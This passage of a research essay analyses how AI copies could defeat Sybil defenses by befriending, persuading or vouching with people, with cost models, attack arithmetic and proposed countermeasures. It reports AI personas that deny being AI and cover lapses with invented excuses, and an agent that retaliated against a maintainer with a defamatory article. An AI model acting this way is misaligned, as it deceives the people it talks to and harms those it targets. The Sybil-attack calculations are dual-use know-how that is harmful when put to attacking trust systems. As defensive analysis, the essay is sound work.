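Links among the bots may have helped too. Facebook blocked 93% of the 15 accounts in a pilot where the bots neither befriended each other nor posted updates, compared with 20% in the main experiment. The pilot was small, and because it differed from the main experiment in both ways, it can't show which difference mattered. But copies that befriend each other could look more like ordinary users and survive long enough to win more attack edges.

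Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that it was "not safe" to assume that fakes on Facebook have few links to real users. At the same success rate, about 3,300 bots would win 100,000 attack edges, the point at which SybilLimit's guarantee ends in a network of a million users. But they would have to send about 280,000 requests, which would be much more conspicuous in that network than 8,570 requests were among Facebook's 750 million users. People may also be warier now than in 2011. However, the bots in the 2011 study did not answer messages, and a current AI copy would.

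### Regular conversation

In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend strangers by text, build trust through weeks of regular conversation, and then steer them into fake investments. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether an AI could do the befriending.

For a week, 22 volunteers each texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers told the volunteers that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent's software split long replies into short messages, added typing errors and delays, and kept the agent offline overnight. The software also gave the agent summaries of earlier days' chats and prompted it to get back in touch after a long silence.

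The volunteers trusted the AI partner more than the human one and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The difference was clearest in emotional trust and feelings of connection. One volunteer called the AI "a very good listener".

The study was small, and its human partners were university staff who chatted as part of their jobs, so they may have been easier to beat than a real friend or a practised scammer. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, so the result is weak evidence of whether an AI could hold the attention of someone free to stop replying.

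A larger experiment found that people can start to feel close to an AI within minutes. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions with a stranger. The stranger's answers came either from a person or from PaLM 2, an older Google model. When the questions were personal and the students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real people. The AI's answers contained more personal detail, which seems to have increased the closeness. All the answers were written in advance, so none of the AI's answers responded to what the students said.

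The evidence covering the longest period comes from people who know they are talking to an AI. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of the 439 had stopped using the service. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had quit may have been less likely to answer the second survey, so the true dropout rate could be higher. Even so, many users kept up a relationship with an AI for a year, which would easily meet Yu's test of regular written conversation.

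### Whether people notice

Copies that pose as people would lose their friends if those friends found out. Some of Gressel and colleagues' volunteers did become suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided the partner was human. One asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name, it said it had a bad memory, and the volunteer accepted that.

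Asking an account whether it is an AI doesn't help if its operator has prepared for the question. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then asked them 300 times in all whether they were AI. None of the replies disclosed it.

After the week, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. A warning can evidently make people reinterpret what they have seen. But these volunteers had only two partners to choose between and knew that exactly one was an AI. Someone with 150 online contacts, any number of which might be copies, would have a much harder job.

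Facebook users flagged 20 of the 102 socialbots as spam, and Facebook blocked those accounts. Boshmaf and colleagues saw no sign that Facebook had noticed the campaign as a whole. Copies of one AI model might be easier to catch as a group, because they may share turns of phrase, and a person who exposes one copy could tell others what to look for.

Many people would have to notice and unfriend the copies to make a difference. Suppose copies send one request to everybody in a network of a million, and 19.3% accept, as in the socialbots' first round. That creates 193,000 attack edges, and nearly half of those who accepted would have to realize their mistake and unfriend the copy to bring the number below 100,000. If nine in ten did so, only 19,300 attack edges would remain. The operator could then try again with different copies, and the total would pass 100,000 in the sixth round if people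 kept accepting and unfriending at the same rates.

### How many AI friends people have room for

People can keep up only so many friendships. Isenmann's figure of about 150 stable relationships includes many fairly distant ones, and close friends are far fewer. This limits copies because they compete for people's time with each other and with everybody else. If each of 10,000 copies had one close friend among the fund's 1,000 people, each person would be close friends with ten copies on average.

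One AI friend for every ten people would be enough to defeat SybilLimit, so a limit on close friendships would protect these systems only if most people could not take on even one more.

Some people seem to make room for AI companions by seeing less of other people. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users of these companions spent less time with people in person. The association was modest, and the causation could run the other way, since people who lack company may turn to a companion. If companions displace friends, the trust graph would lose links between people in the same places where it gained links to copies.

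### What has happened at scale

An operator would have to repeat, with thousands of people at once, what Gressel and colleagues' AI did. Scam companies already do this with human workers. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of whom made first contact with targets and built their trust. Workers at such companies, many of them victims of trafficking, handle dozens of conversations at a time, so a division that size could have several thousand under way. An attacker with that many coerced workers could already have won enough links to prove Yu and colleagues wrong without any AI.

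All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. None reported that AI had completely taken over trust-building. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than access to AI models. The researchers expect that to change as prices fall.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) forecast attacks on a larger scale in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They describe groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate while varying their tone, and adapt to responses. They argue that one adversary could run thousands of these personas, map a social network, and infiltrate particular communities. An operator seeking attack edges would need much the same abilities. But their paper is about influencing opinion,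 and they present the harms as "conditional claims" about what may happen.

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, in which the people supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms.

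Simulations can't yet supply the missing evidence. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated influence campaigns on an artificial social network with up to 100,000 agents. The civilians were also AI agents, and a fixed rule determined how far each message could change their views. The researchers say the results don't estimate real-world persuasion, and the results are even weaker evidence of how many real people would befriend a persona.

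Moltbook, the network with 1.5 million registered AI agents and 17,000 human owners, is a real case of agents interacting in large numbers. It could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, and Wiz described it as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The agents formed many links, but the links were shallow. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) maps 70,145 links among 5,981 agents, counting a link when one agent has replied to another. Only about 20% of the links ran in both directions, compared with 30% to 70% in some human networks, and at least half of the agents had replied to at most one other. The agents also clustered into triangles more than people do in nearly all the human networks considered in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026).

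A platform might use such differences to spot a region of copies, until an operator had the copies imitate a human network, as in the twin attack. Moltbook shows how easily copies can link to each other. But none of these links connects an agent to a person who trusts it, so they can't be used to estimate how many attack edges copies could win.

### Willingness to vouch

The closest thing to a test of vouching came on the last day of Gressel and colleagues' experiment, when each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partner 18% (about four). The apps may explain part of the gap, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. Installing an app, like vouching, is a small favor that a trusted contact might ask for. But vouching also means telling other people that they can rely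 on the contact, so someone willing to install an app might refuse to vouch.

AI models are good at getting people to say yes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and professional fundraisers in almost 19,000 conversations. In one experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p.

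The AI's advantage in changing people's opinions seems to have come from how much it wrote. It produced replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, although people found it more humanlike. A copy posing as a person would have to write within the same limits. It would still be as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater, and its operator could run thousands of copies at once.

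The effects mostly wore off. The AI's influence on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the effect on giving had disappeared after four and a half months. Fading matters less for a vouch, because it stays on record after the person who gave it loses enthusiasm. A certification in the Ğ1 lasts for two years, though a copy might find it harder to get the same person to renew it.

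*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best evidence that regular conversation does not easily turn into influence. The researchers paid 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. Over eight weeks, it argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. This shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change other participants' minds shifted support by 21 points.

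The covert approach did badly partly because the chatbot had so few chances to use it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the people the chatbot was supposed to influence never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A lack of trust wasn't the reason, since participants' trust in the chatbot had risen slightly during the four weeks before the persuasion began, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

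A copy that wants a vouch can ask for one instead of waiting for an opening. In that respect, the conversation that moved opinion by 21 points is the better comparison. But asking openly gives people a reason to wonder why a friend wants a vouch, and Velez and colleagues expect that open persuasion by AI companies would be more likely to provoke a backlash. Velez and colleagues measured opinions about a policy, Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and gifts of up to £1, and neither team asked anyone to vouch for the AI.

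Even without a measured success rate, we can calculate what rate would be high enough. If 10,000 copies each ask 100 people in a network of a million, and one request in ten succeeds, the copies get 100,000 vouches. If each copy asks 1,000 people, a success rate of one in a hundred yields the same number, although the average person would then hear from ten different copies and might well become suspicious. The scarce-link assumption holds only if the great majority of people refuse every copy that asks them.

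### People who knowingly vouch for an AI

AI copies may not need to deceive anyone to win these links. Among people still using Character.AI after a year, 42% described their chatbot as a supportive companion and about 4% as a romantic or intimate partner. Someone who has confided in the same companion for a year might vouch for it willingly.

Knowing that a partner is an AI puts people off somewhat. When Kleinert and colleagues told students that their partner was an AI, the students wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it, but still felt closer than they had at the start. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions and named agency as one of the factors that shape these relationships. People who think their companion has a will of its own could sincerely believe that it is a separate participant.

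Whether someone can honestly vouch for an AI they know is an AI depends on the system. ERC-8107 is meant for endorsing AI agents, but in Proof of Humanity the vouch would be false, because members vouch that someone is a person. The graph looks the same in both cases, and better AI detection wouldn't help, because the person vouching already knows it's an AI.

AI companions are common enough for it to matter whether people vouch for their own. In a survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, about three-quarters of American teenagers had used one. If one person in ten vouched for their companion, SybilLimit's guarantee would no longer hold, even if no companion ever approached a stranger.

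The companions might all run on one company's model, and the company could change how they behave at any time. Velez and colleagues give the example of Grok, a chatbot that in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A hundred thousand people could each vouch in good faith for a companion they knew well, and a single change to the model could then direct how all the companions voted.

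### Meeting in person

Yu and BrightID both accept video calls as evidence of a real connection, but scammers have learned to fake them. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues described short "verification" calls with face-swapping software as routine, and some operations used human stand-ins for the rare calls that victims asked for. These calls were brief and run by people, so they don't show that an AI could pass a long one by itself.

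A copy could attend a meeting in person only through a human stand-in. If a stand-in met several members under different names, two of them might talk to each other and discover that they had met the same person. At five meetings a day per stand-in, 100,000 meetings would take 20,000 working days, or a year's work for about 80 people. The division in Myanmar had more staff than that, so a determined criminal group could manage it, but it would have to pay wages and travel for each link.

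An operator might need far fewer meetings. In the Ğ1, Isenmann's tactic would get the first five copies admitted with 15 meetings. Those copies could then certify others without meeting anyone, as far as the Ğ1's other rules allowed.

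## Trust histories built in parallel

Many systems also consider an account's age and behavior, giving new members few rights at first and more after months of good conduct. This waiting period delays even copies that can make friends quickly, but it doesn't limit their number, because they can all wait at the same time.

### Why newcomers pay dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when people can drop a name with a bad reputation and take a new one for free. In its model, members of a large group meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

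When names are permanent, the group can keep cooperation going by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If changing names is free, a cheat can take the 2 points and come back as a stranger.

In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating even though established members sometimes cheat them. If members usually stay for many rounds, cheating newcomers half the time is enough. Half of all newcomers lose 1 point in their first meeting instead of earning 1, so the average newcomer is 1 point worse off. This loss cancels what a member would gain by cheating once and starting again under a new name.

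Established members get back only half of what newcomers lose, so the group as a whole is worse off. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does much better in a large group where a few members make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble. Honest newcomers must put up with some bad treatment as long as new names are free.

Online traders have imposed worse terms on newcomers in different ways. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's check to clear before sending the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first.

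Yu and colleagues rejected past conduct as a defense because Sybil identities can behave well at first and attack later. For Friedman and Resnick's dues to deter this, the dues must be at least as large as the gain from cheating. In their model, cheating always gains 1 point, so dues of 1 point are enough. If a good record eventually gave a member access to the fund's bank account, the dues would have to match the balance, and few honest people would join.

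Friedman and Resnick also assume that each member uses one name at a time. An operator with 10,000 copies can use 10,000 names at once, and the effect depends on the kind of dues. If each newcomer must pay $10, the copies pay $100,000 in total. But if members can choose whom they deal with, new copies can pay their dues to older copies, and the operator keeps the money. If the dues are a year's wait, all the copies can wait during the same year.

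### What it costs to wait together

Suppose the fund admits only accounts that are at least a year old. A person who cheats the fund and loses their account has to wait a year before trying again. But an operator can open a new account every day. After the first year, one of these accounts becomes eligible each day, so the operator can cheat the fund daily while about 365 others are not yet old enough.

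The accounts also need to behave well in the meantime. That used to take hours of human work, but AI copies can answer questions or fix small bugs while their operator pays only for the computation.

An account's record can also outlast the copy that earned it. The operator can duplicate that copy with all its memories and put the duplicate, called a fork, in charge of the account with new instructions. People sometimes buy aged accounts, but unlike those buyers, a fork remembers the previous holder's conversations.

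Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out how much an attacker saves when identities share resources. Suppose a resource such as a phone number costs *K* and can support *m* identities, and each identity also costs *c* on its own. If every identity has its own resource, *n* identities cost *n*(*K* + *c*). If they share, the cost is

$$K\left\lceil\frac{n}{m}\right\rceil+nc$$

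where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of resources. Maleki and colleagues call the saving identity amortization.

They tested the idea on prices that other researchers had published for phone-verified Google accounts. A code that verified one account cost $0.14. A SIM card cost $0.14 to $0.42 and could verify at least five accounts. Sixty accounts would cost $8.74 with a code each, but $2.02 to $5.38 with twelve SIM cards. Anyone who assumed one code per account would therefore overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The prices date from 2013 and 2014, so the factor is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to what an attack costs today.

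A site can remove this saving by limiting how many accounts may share a phone number. At the higher SIM price, a limit of three is enough. Raising the price of a code would be worse, because honest users would pay it and the attacker, who buys SIM cards instead, would not.

Maleki and colleagues leave time out of their model, but a waiting period acts like a resource that any number of identities can share. Limits on sharing can't prevent this, because 10,000 accounts opened on the same day all become a year old on the same day. The fund could limit how many accounts open each day, but copies could take most of the places.

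For a worked example, suppose the fund requires each account to be a year old and to have done one small, useful job every week. Assume the following costs:

- The operator pays $2,000 once for software to run the copies.
- A server costs $20 a month and can handle 240 jobs a week. Those are the figures for a coding agent that zk0x (2026) describes in *I Sent 240 PRs to Open Source Repos Using an AI Agent*.
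- Each account needs one American phone check at $0.26.
- Each job uses $0.10 worth of an AI model's time.

| | 1 identity | 10,000 identities |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Servers for a year | $240 | $10,080 |
| Phone checks | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| AI model use | $5.20 | $52,000 |
| Total | $2,245 | $66,680 |
| Cost per identity | $2,245 | $6.67 |
| Waiting time | 1 year | 1 year |

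Multiplying the cost of one identity by 10,000 gives $22 million, more than 300 times the actual total cost. The copies would collect $100,000 from the fund's first payout, so the operator would profit immediately. Doing the work by hand, at 15 minutes per job, would take about 65 people working full time for the year.

The result depends heavily on how often people accept the work. Projects accepted 72 of zk0x's 240 proposed changes, or 30%. At that rate, the copies would have to attempt more than three jobs for each success, raising the total cost to about $211,000. The operator would then need three payouts to make a profit. But zk0x's agent earned more than $500 during its week, so building a record can pay for itself.

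Somebody also has to check the work. Ten thousand copies doing one job a week would produce 520,000 jobs in a year. If the fund's 1,000 human members split the checking evenly and spent five minutes on each job, each member would spend about 43 hours a year on it. If the members refused and the fund let accounts approve each other's work, the copies could approve one another's jobs.

### Contribution records on GitHub

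The best-known case of an attacker exploiting a good record centered on a single account and took more than two years. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending improvements to xz Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Other accounts with almost no history pressed the volunteer who ran the project to accept more help, and Jia Tan became a maintainer who could release new versions. In February and March 2024 the account released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

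Whoever ran the account had put more than two years of skilled work into one project. An operator with 100 capable AI copies could put that much work into each of 100 projects over the same period.

AI agents are already building track records on GitHub. In February 2026, one calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database program, offering help and mentioning its accepted work elsewhere. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), it had proposed changes to dozens of projects, 22 of which had accepted its code. Its GitHub profile didn't identify it as an AI, and Lawson knew only from the email. Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, warned that this kind of "reputation farming" could enable attacks on important software. Kai Gritun seems to have been looking for customers, since it also advertised paid services.

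A long list of accepted changes may also come mostly from a few projects that accept changes easily. Three projects accounted for 82% of zk0x's accepted changes. Another project that relied on the total would in effect rely on the judgement of those three projects' maintainers, much as it would if it copied their lists of approved contributors through Vouch.

The maintainers of matplotlib, a Python charting library, turned away an agent called MJ Rathbun because it was an agent. They require a human who understands any new code to be involved in submitting it. The agent had proposed a small speed improvement in response to an issue that, as Willison (2026) noted, was labeled "Good first issue". Projects use that label for easy tasks that let newcomers learn and earn some trust, so an agent that takes one also takes that chance from a person.

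Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent then researched his past contributions and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It later apologized. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that nobody could tell at first whose computer the agent was running on, though the operator eventually came forward. He also worried that a future employer's AI might find the article and believe it. If one agent can damage a person's record, many copies could do the same, and their complaints would seem to come from separate sources.

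Matplotlib's rule depends on recognising agents or on their operators being honest. Fedora, a Linux project, requires contributors to disclose their use of AI, but after an incident there, LinuxSecurity pointed out that such policies can't force anyone to tell the truth. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes a more practical check used by AutoGPT, a project for building agents. Contributors must sign an agreement in a browser while logged in to GitHub, which agents are bad at. Agents could quickly get better at this, and a person can also sign for them.

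Meanwhile, volunteers have to check what agents submit. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that agents are flooding maintainers with security reports that lack detail or describe no real flaw. A person still has to read each report, even though an agent can write one in moments.

### Feedback that copies give each other

A record usually includes other people's opinions, and copies can supply those too. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard under which agents collect reviews, warns that Sybil attacks can inflate an agent's reputation. It puts reviews in a common public format and leaves users to decide which reviewers to trust.

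*Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026), a draft standard, makes false records harder to create by requiring both parties to record each deal. If Ana hires an agent, her software signs a proposal and the agent signs a matching agreement. Each party keeps its own numbered log, in which every entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. The agent can't invent a deal with Ana because it lacks her signature, and it can't erase a bad one unnoticed because she keeps her half of the record.

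An agent's score drops to zero if its log ever contains two different entries with the same number. This stops two forks of a copy from both continuing the same log under one key. But an agent may transfer its record to a new key, for example if someone stole the old one. Both keys have to sign the transfer, so an operator who holds both can easily pass the record to a different copy.

Two copies can also sign as many deals with each other as they like. Iftode therefore calculates trust outward from seeds:

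$$\text{trust}=\text{connectivity}\times\text{integrity}\times\text{diversity}$$

Integrity is the share of the log that is intact. Diversity is the number of different partners divided by five, capped at 1. Connectivity depends on how much trust can flow from the seeds to the agent through recorded deals. If none can, the agent's score is zero, however many deals it has made with other copies.

One copy with a real customer can get around this. Suppose the seeds' recorded deals have a total weight of 100, and a copy has done enough work for one seed to account for 10 of it. The copy then records just as many deals with each of the other copies. The calculation measures the flow to each copy separately, so a flow of 10 can reach the first copy and also each copy behind it. Each copy needs five partners for full diversity, and those can all be copies. All 10,000 can therefore score the same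 as the one that did the work, which is the weakness Levien found in methods that judge members separately.

Iftode's draft also allows a method based on random walks from the seeds, which works better here because the copies have to share the visits that come through the first copy.

The draft is stricter with copies that an operator declares. If an operator authorizes 100 agents to act on its behalf, each gets a hundredth of the operator's score, and proven fraud by any of them cuts the operator's score to zero. An operator can avoid both rules by giving each copy its own key and not declaring the connection.

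Prost proposes a reputation system that ranks members by the weakest of several signals, so copies can't make up for a lack of trusted contacts with many good reviews. In simulations on artificial data, networks of fake identities lost rank once their manipulation went beyond a low level. But the system also made honest members' ranks match the quality of their work less closely.

### Swapping identities over time

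Defenses based on the trust graph are also vulnerable over time, because their guarantees limit only how many Sybil identities or attack edges there are at any one moment. In *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* (2015), Liu, Gao and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit this by staying within those limits while changing which identities count toward them.

Suppose SybilLimit lets ten copies into the fund. They vote, and then the operator retires them and registers ten new ones. There are never more than ten at a time, but after 100 rounds they have cast 1,000 votes. Banning a copy for bad conduct achieves little, since the operator was going to replace it anyway.

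Repeated swapping can also break SybilLimit's limit itself. The cap on each final edge rises with the average number of identities accepted per edge, and the counts don't fall when copies leave. Each new batch therefore raises the cap, so the final edges that the operator controls can admit more and more copies at once.

Liu and colleagues tried this on a graph of 46,952 Facebook users, with ten malicious members who had a total of 80 attack edges. The attacker could get more Sybil identities accepted from round to round. According to its theorem, SybilLimit should have tolerated far more attack edges.

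Attack edges can move too. Liu and colleagues imagine an attacker with a monthly budget of *R* who spends *E* a month on keeping up each friendship. The attacker then has

$$g=\frac{R}{E}$$

attack edges at a time, but can let some friendships lapse and start others. Against SybilRank, the attacker can keep the friendships nearest the seeds and replace the rest, so that more trust reaches the Sybil region each time. In Persea, a file-sharing design in which members give part of their storage space's address range to people they invite, the invited members keep their part after the friendship ends. The attacker's share therefore grows even though *g* stays the same.

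Liu and colleagues already listed chatbots as one way to keep friendships going. Cheaper and better AI lowers *E*, so the same budget pays for more attack edges, both at once and over time.

They suggest remedies such as changing the seeds regularly, letting resources expire, and accepting new registrations only in occasional batches. They concede that batches would only slow the attack on SybilLimit, and honest newcomers would have to wait too. A one-year minimum age would delay new replacements, but an operator who has aged 10,000 copies together already has replacements ready.

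### What a good record proves

A record of accepted work is good evidence of competence. A copy that has written 70 sound changes to a program can probably write another, and so can a fork with the same model and instructions. GitHub reports that AutoGPT's maintainers now almost never receive changes that don't work, although they do receive some that don't fit their plans.

A copy's record is weaker evidence of future conduct than a person's, because the operator can change the copy's instructions overnight. It is also no evidence that two accounts have separate operators. Suppose a project requires two trusted members to approve every change, and 1% of members with good records are secretly hostile. The chance that both approvers are hostile is one in 10,000 if they are unconnected people, but one in 100 if they are copies under the same operator. The two members could have the same flawless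 records in either case.

Maleki and colleagues note that shared resources, such as a phone number used by several accounts, may also help defenders group identities. Ten thousand accounts opened on one day and run from 42 servers would be easy to spot. The operator could spread the openings over a year and pay for more internet addresses, which would raise the cost. But housemates share internet addresses and families share phones, so a strict rule would also wrongly group separate people.

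Friedman and Resnick's remedy is to verify that members are separate people before any of them has a record. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and gives them a single pseudonym for each community, which they can never replace. The intermediary signs the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Members keep their privacy, and newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they earn trust, because nobody can start again under an equally trusted name. The scheme works only if the intermediary can already tell one applicant from another.

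## Ways to make links to people scarce again

If AI copies can win enough human friends to overwhelm SybilLimit, defenders could make each friendship harder to get, treat refused friend requests as evidence against the sender, settle for a weaker guarantee, or punish people who vouch for copies.

### Phone calls, friend limits and gatherings

SybilGuard's designers meant a link to take more effort than a click. Yu and colleagues have friends exchange their secret keys by phone, and suggest that members limit themselves to about 30 friends each. Earlier research had found that networks can be fast mixing even when everyone has few friends, so the limit shouldn't weaken the defense.

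The limit also reduces the damage done by someone who befriends every copy that asks. With 30 places, the worst case is 15 copies and 15 people, which lets through at most 15 of the copies' routes in any one forwarding table.

But copies can spread their friendships thinly across the members. The fund's 1,000 members have 30,000 places between them, and 50 to 100 friendships could let in as many copies as there are people. Phone calls are also a weak obstacle, because copies with synthetic voices can hold thousands at once.

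In-person meetings are harder to multiply. Isenmann describes the currencies PopCoin and Encointer, which admit users who attend a gathering, where each person receives a token. If all gatherings take place at the same time, a stand-in can collect only one token, so an operator with 10,000 copies needs 10,000 stand-ins. At $20 each, they would cost $200,000, which the fund's payouts would cover after two rounds. To keep the operator from profiting, tokens would have to expire after two payouts at most, and every honest member would have to keep coming back for new ones.

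Gatherings like these don't use the trust graph. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), which evaluates them under the name "pseudonym parties", argues that social trust "solves the wrong problem". Even if Ella sincerely trusts her chat companion, her trust is no evidence that its operator runs only one copy.

### Credentials for Linux developers

The First Person Project is trying to combine friendships with proof that each friend is a separate person. It began at the Linux Foundation and is intended to be used first for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

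Kernel developers already have a web of trust. A newcomer's key needs signatures from two existing developers, and one Linux Foundation employee maintains the collection of keys by hand, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*. Three human signatures would be enough to get two AI copies in, because the first could sign for the second. Those two could then sign for all the rest, unless the employee noticed.

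Under the new scheme, Alice shows Bob a code on her phone and he scans it. Their phones exchange new identifiers that Alice and Bob will use only with each other. Each phone then signs a "relationship credential" containing both identifiers and the date.

This takes moments. In one day at an event in February 2026, 200 people used an app of this kind to make more than 650 connections with each other, or about 6.5 each. They also made more than 250 with AI agents. If connections alone were enough, one stand-in could collect dozens at a conference.

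The scarce document is the second one, a personhood credential, which a community issues at most once to each member. Drummond Reed, who directs the cooperative behind the project, explained at a January 2026 meeting that a relationship counts only if both sides can prove they hold personhood credentials, and that two people can prove only one relationship within a community (W3C, *CCG Atlantic Weekly 2026-01-20*, 2026). That would restore the limit that SybilGuard assumed. Five copies run by one operator would need five personhood credentials to count as five of Alice's friends.

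Members would prove these facts with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could show that she had three qualifying relationships without naming anyone. Reed called this "one of the remaining hard problems".

Whether this works depends on who issues the personhood credentials. Reed's examples include employers, universities, professional associations and notaries who check passports. Each would prevent duplicates only among its own members, and Reed expects an ordinary person to hold perhaps a dozen credentials. A fund that accepted credentials from all twelve issuers could pay the same person twelve times unless it could tell that the credentials belonged to one person. If one issuer were careless, AI copies could get credentials there and befriend people elsewhere just as before.

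Operators could also rent credentials. The design gives each member a software agent, which may be an AI, to exchange credentials on the member's behalf. A member could rent out that role to an operator while remaining the official holder. In the xz attack, which the project's supporters often cite, a credential would only have shown that a real person was behind the Jia Tan account, and an organisation that can pay for two years of skilled programming can also send someone to collect a credential.

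The Linux Foundation released the first code in February 2026 and hoped to have a version for kernel maintainers to review by October 8. Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) still presented the scheme as a proposal in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, their description of a conference talk scheduled for October 7, and promised to demonstrate that it was ready for the kernel to adopt. At that point, kernel developers were still using the old web of trust.

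### Counting refused requests

Social networks that can't ask everyone for a personhood credential can at least see whose friend requests people refuse. Yang and colleagues found that people on RenRen accepted only 26% of friend requests from fake accounts. The fake accounts' friends were also rarely friends with each other, with an average clustering coefficient of 0.0006, compared with 0.0386 for real users.

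Yang and colleagues therefore suggested flagging any account that had fewer than half its friend requests accepted and a clustering coefficient below 0.01. The rule caught more than 98% of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of real users. Alvisi and colleagues point out that a slightly better attacker could pass both tests by sending requests to its own fakes, which would always accept. They still recommend the acceptance-rate check, because fakes that have to befriend each other are easier to catch with methods that look for a sparse cut.

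A short calculation gives the number of friendships among copies that the check requires. Suppose a copy sends *A* requests to people, who accept a share *p* of them, and *B* requests to other copies, which accept them all. To reach a required acceptance rate *T*, it needs

$$\frac{pA+B}{A+B}\ge T,\qquad\text{or}\qquad B(1-T)\ge A(T-p)$$

The copy wins *pA* attack edges, so for each one it must send at least this many requests to other copies:

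$$\frac{B}{pA}\ge\frac{T-p}{p(1-T)}$$

With *T* at 50%, the results are:

| Share of requests that people accept | Links to copies needed per attack edge |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 19.3% (the Facebook socialbots' first round) | 3.2 |
| 26% (RenRen's fakes) | 1.8 |
| 40% | 0.5 |
| 50% or more | 0 |

(For the first row, Alvisi and colleagues give seven. Their formula allows attack edges to make up one-eighth of a copy's links, while the exact limit is one-ninth.)

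A script can create eight links between copies instantly, so the check matters only if those links expose the group. At 10% acceptance, they may not. For every attack edge, the eight links add 16 to the copies' friend counts, since each link counts for two copies, and the attack edge adds one more. The conductance of the copies' region can then be as high as 1/17, or about 6%. Some large groups of real Facebook users have a conductance of only 2%, so a program looking for the sparsest cut would find those people first.

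People would have to refuse more than 96% of the copies' requests to force the copies below 2%. The site could instead raise the required acceptance rate to 74%, but it would then flag real users if people turned down more than about a quarter of their requests.

A different use of refusals stopped helping at about the same point. *SybilFence* (2013) describes a system that reduces the weight of a member's links when people refuse that member's requests. In its simulations, people refused 60% of requests from fakes. If each refusal cancels two-thirds of a link, the six refusals in every ten requests cancel the four acceptances. But once people also refused 25% of real users' requests, the system did worse than SybilRank, which ignores refusals. *SybilFence* considers this unlikely in practice because real users ask people they know, but a newcomer who knows nobody has to ask strangers.

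The socialbots' acceptance rate among friends of friends was 54.6%, which is high enough for a copy to pass without any links to other copies. Copies can also avoid refusals altogether by making themselves useful in a discussion group and waiting for people to befriend them.

### Testing who refuses

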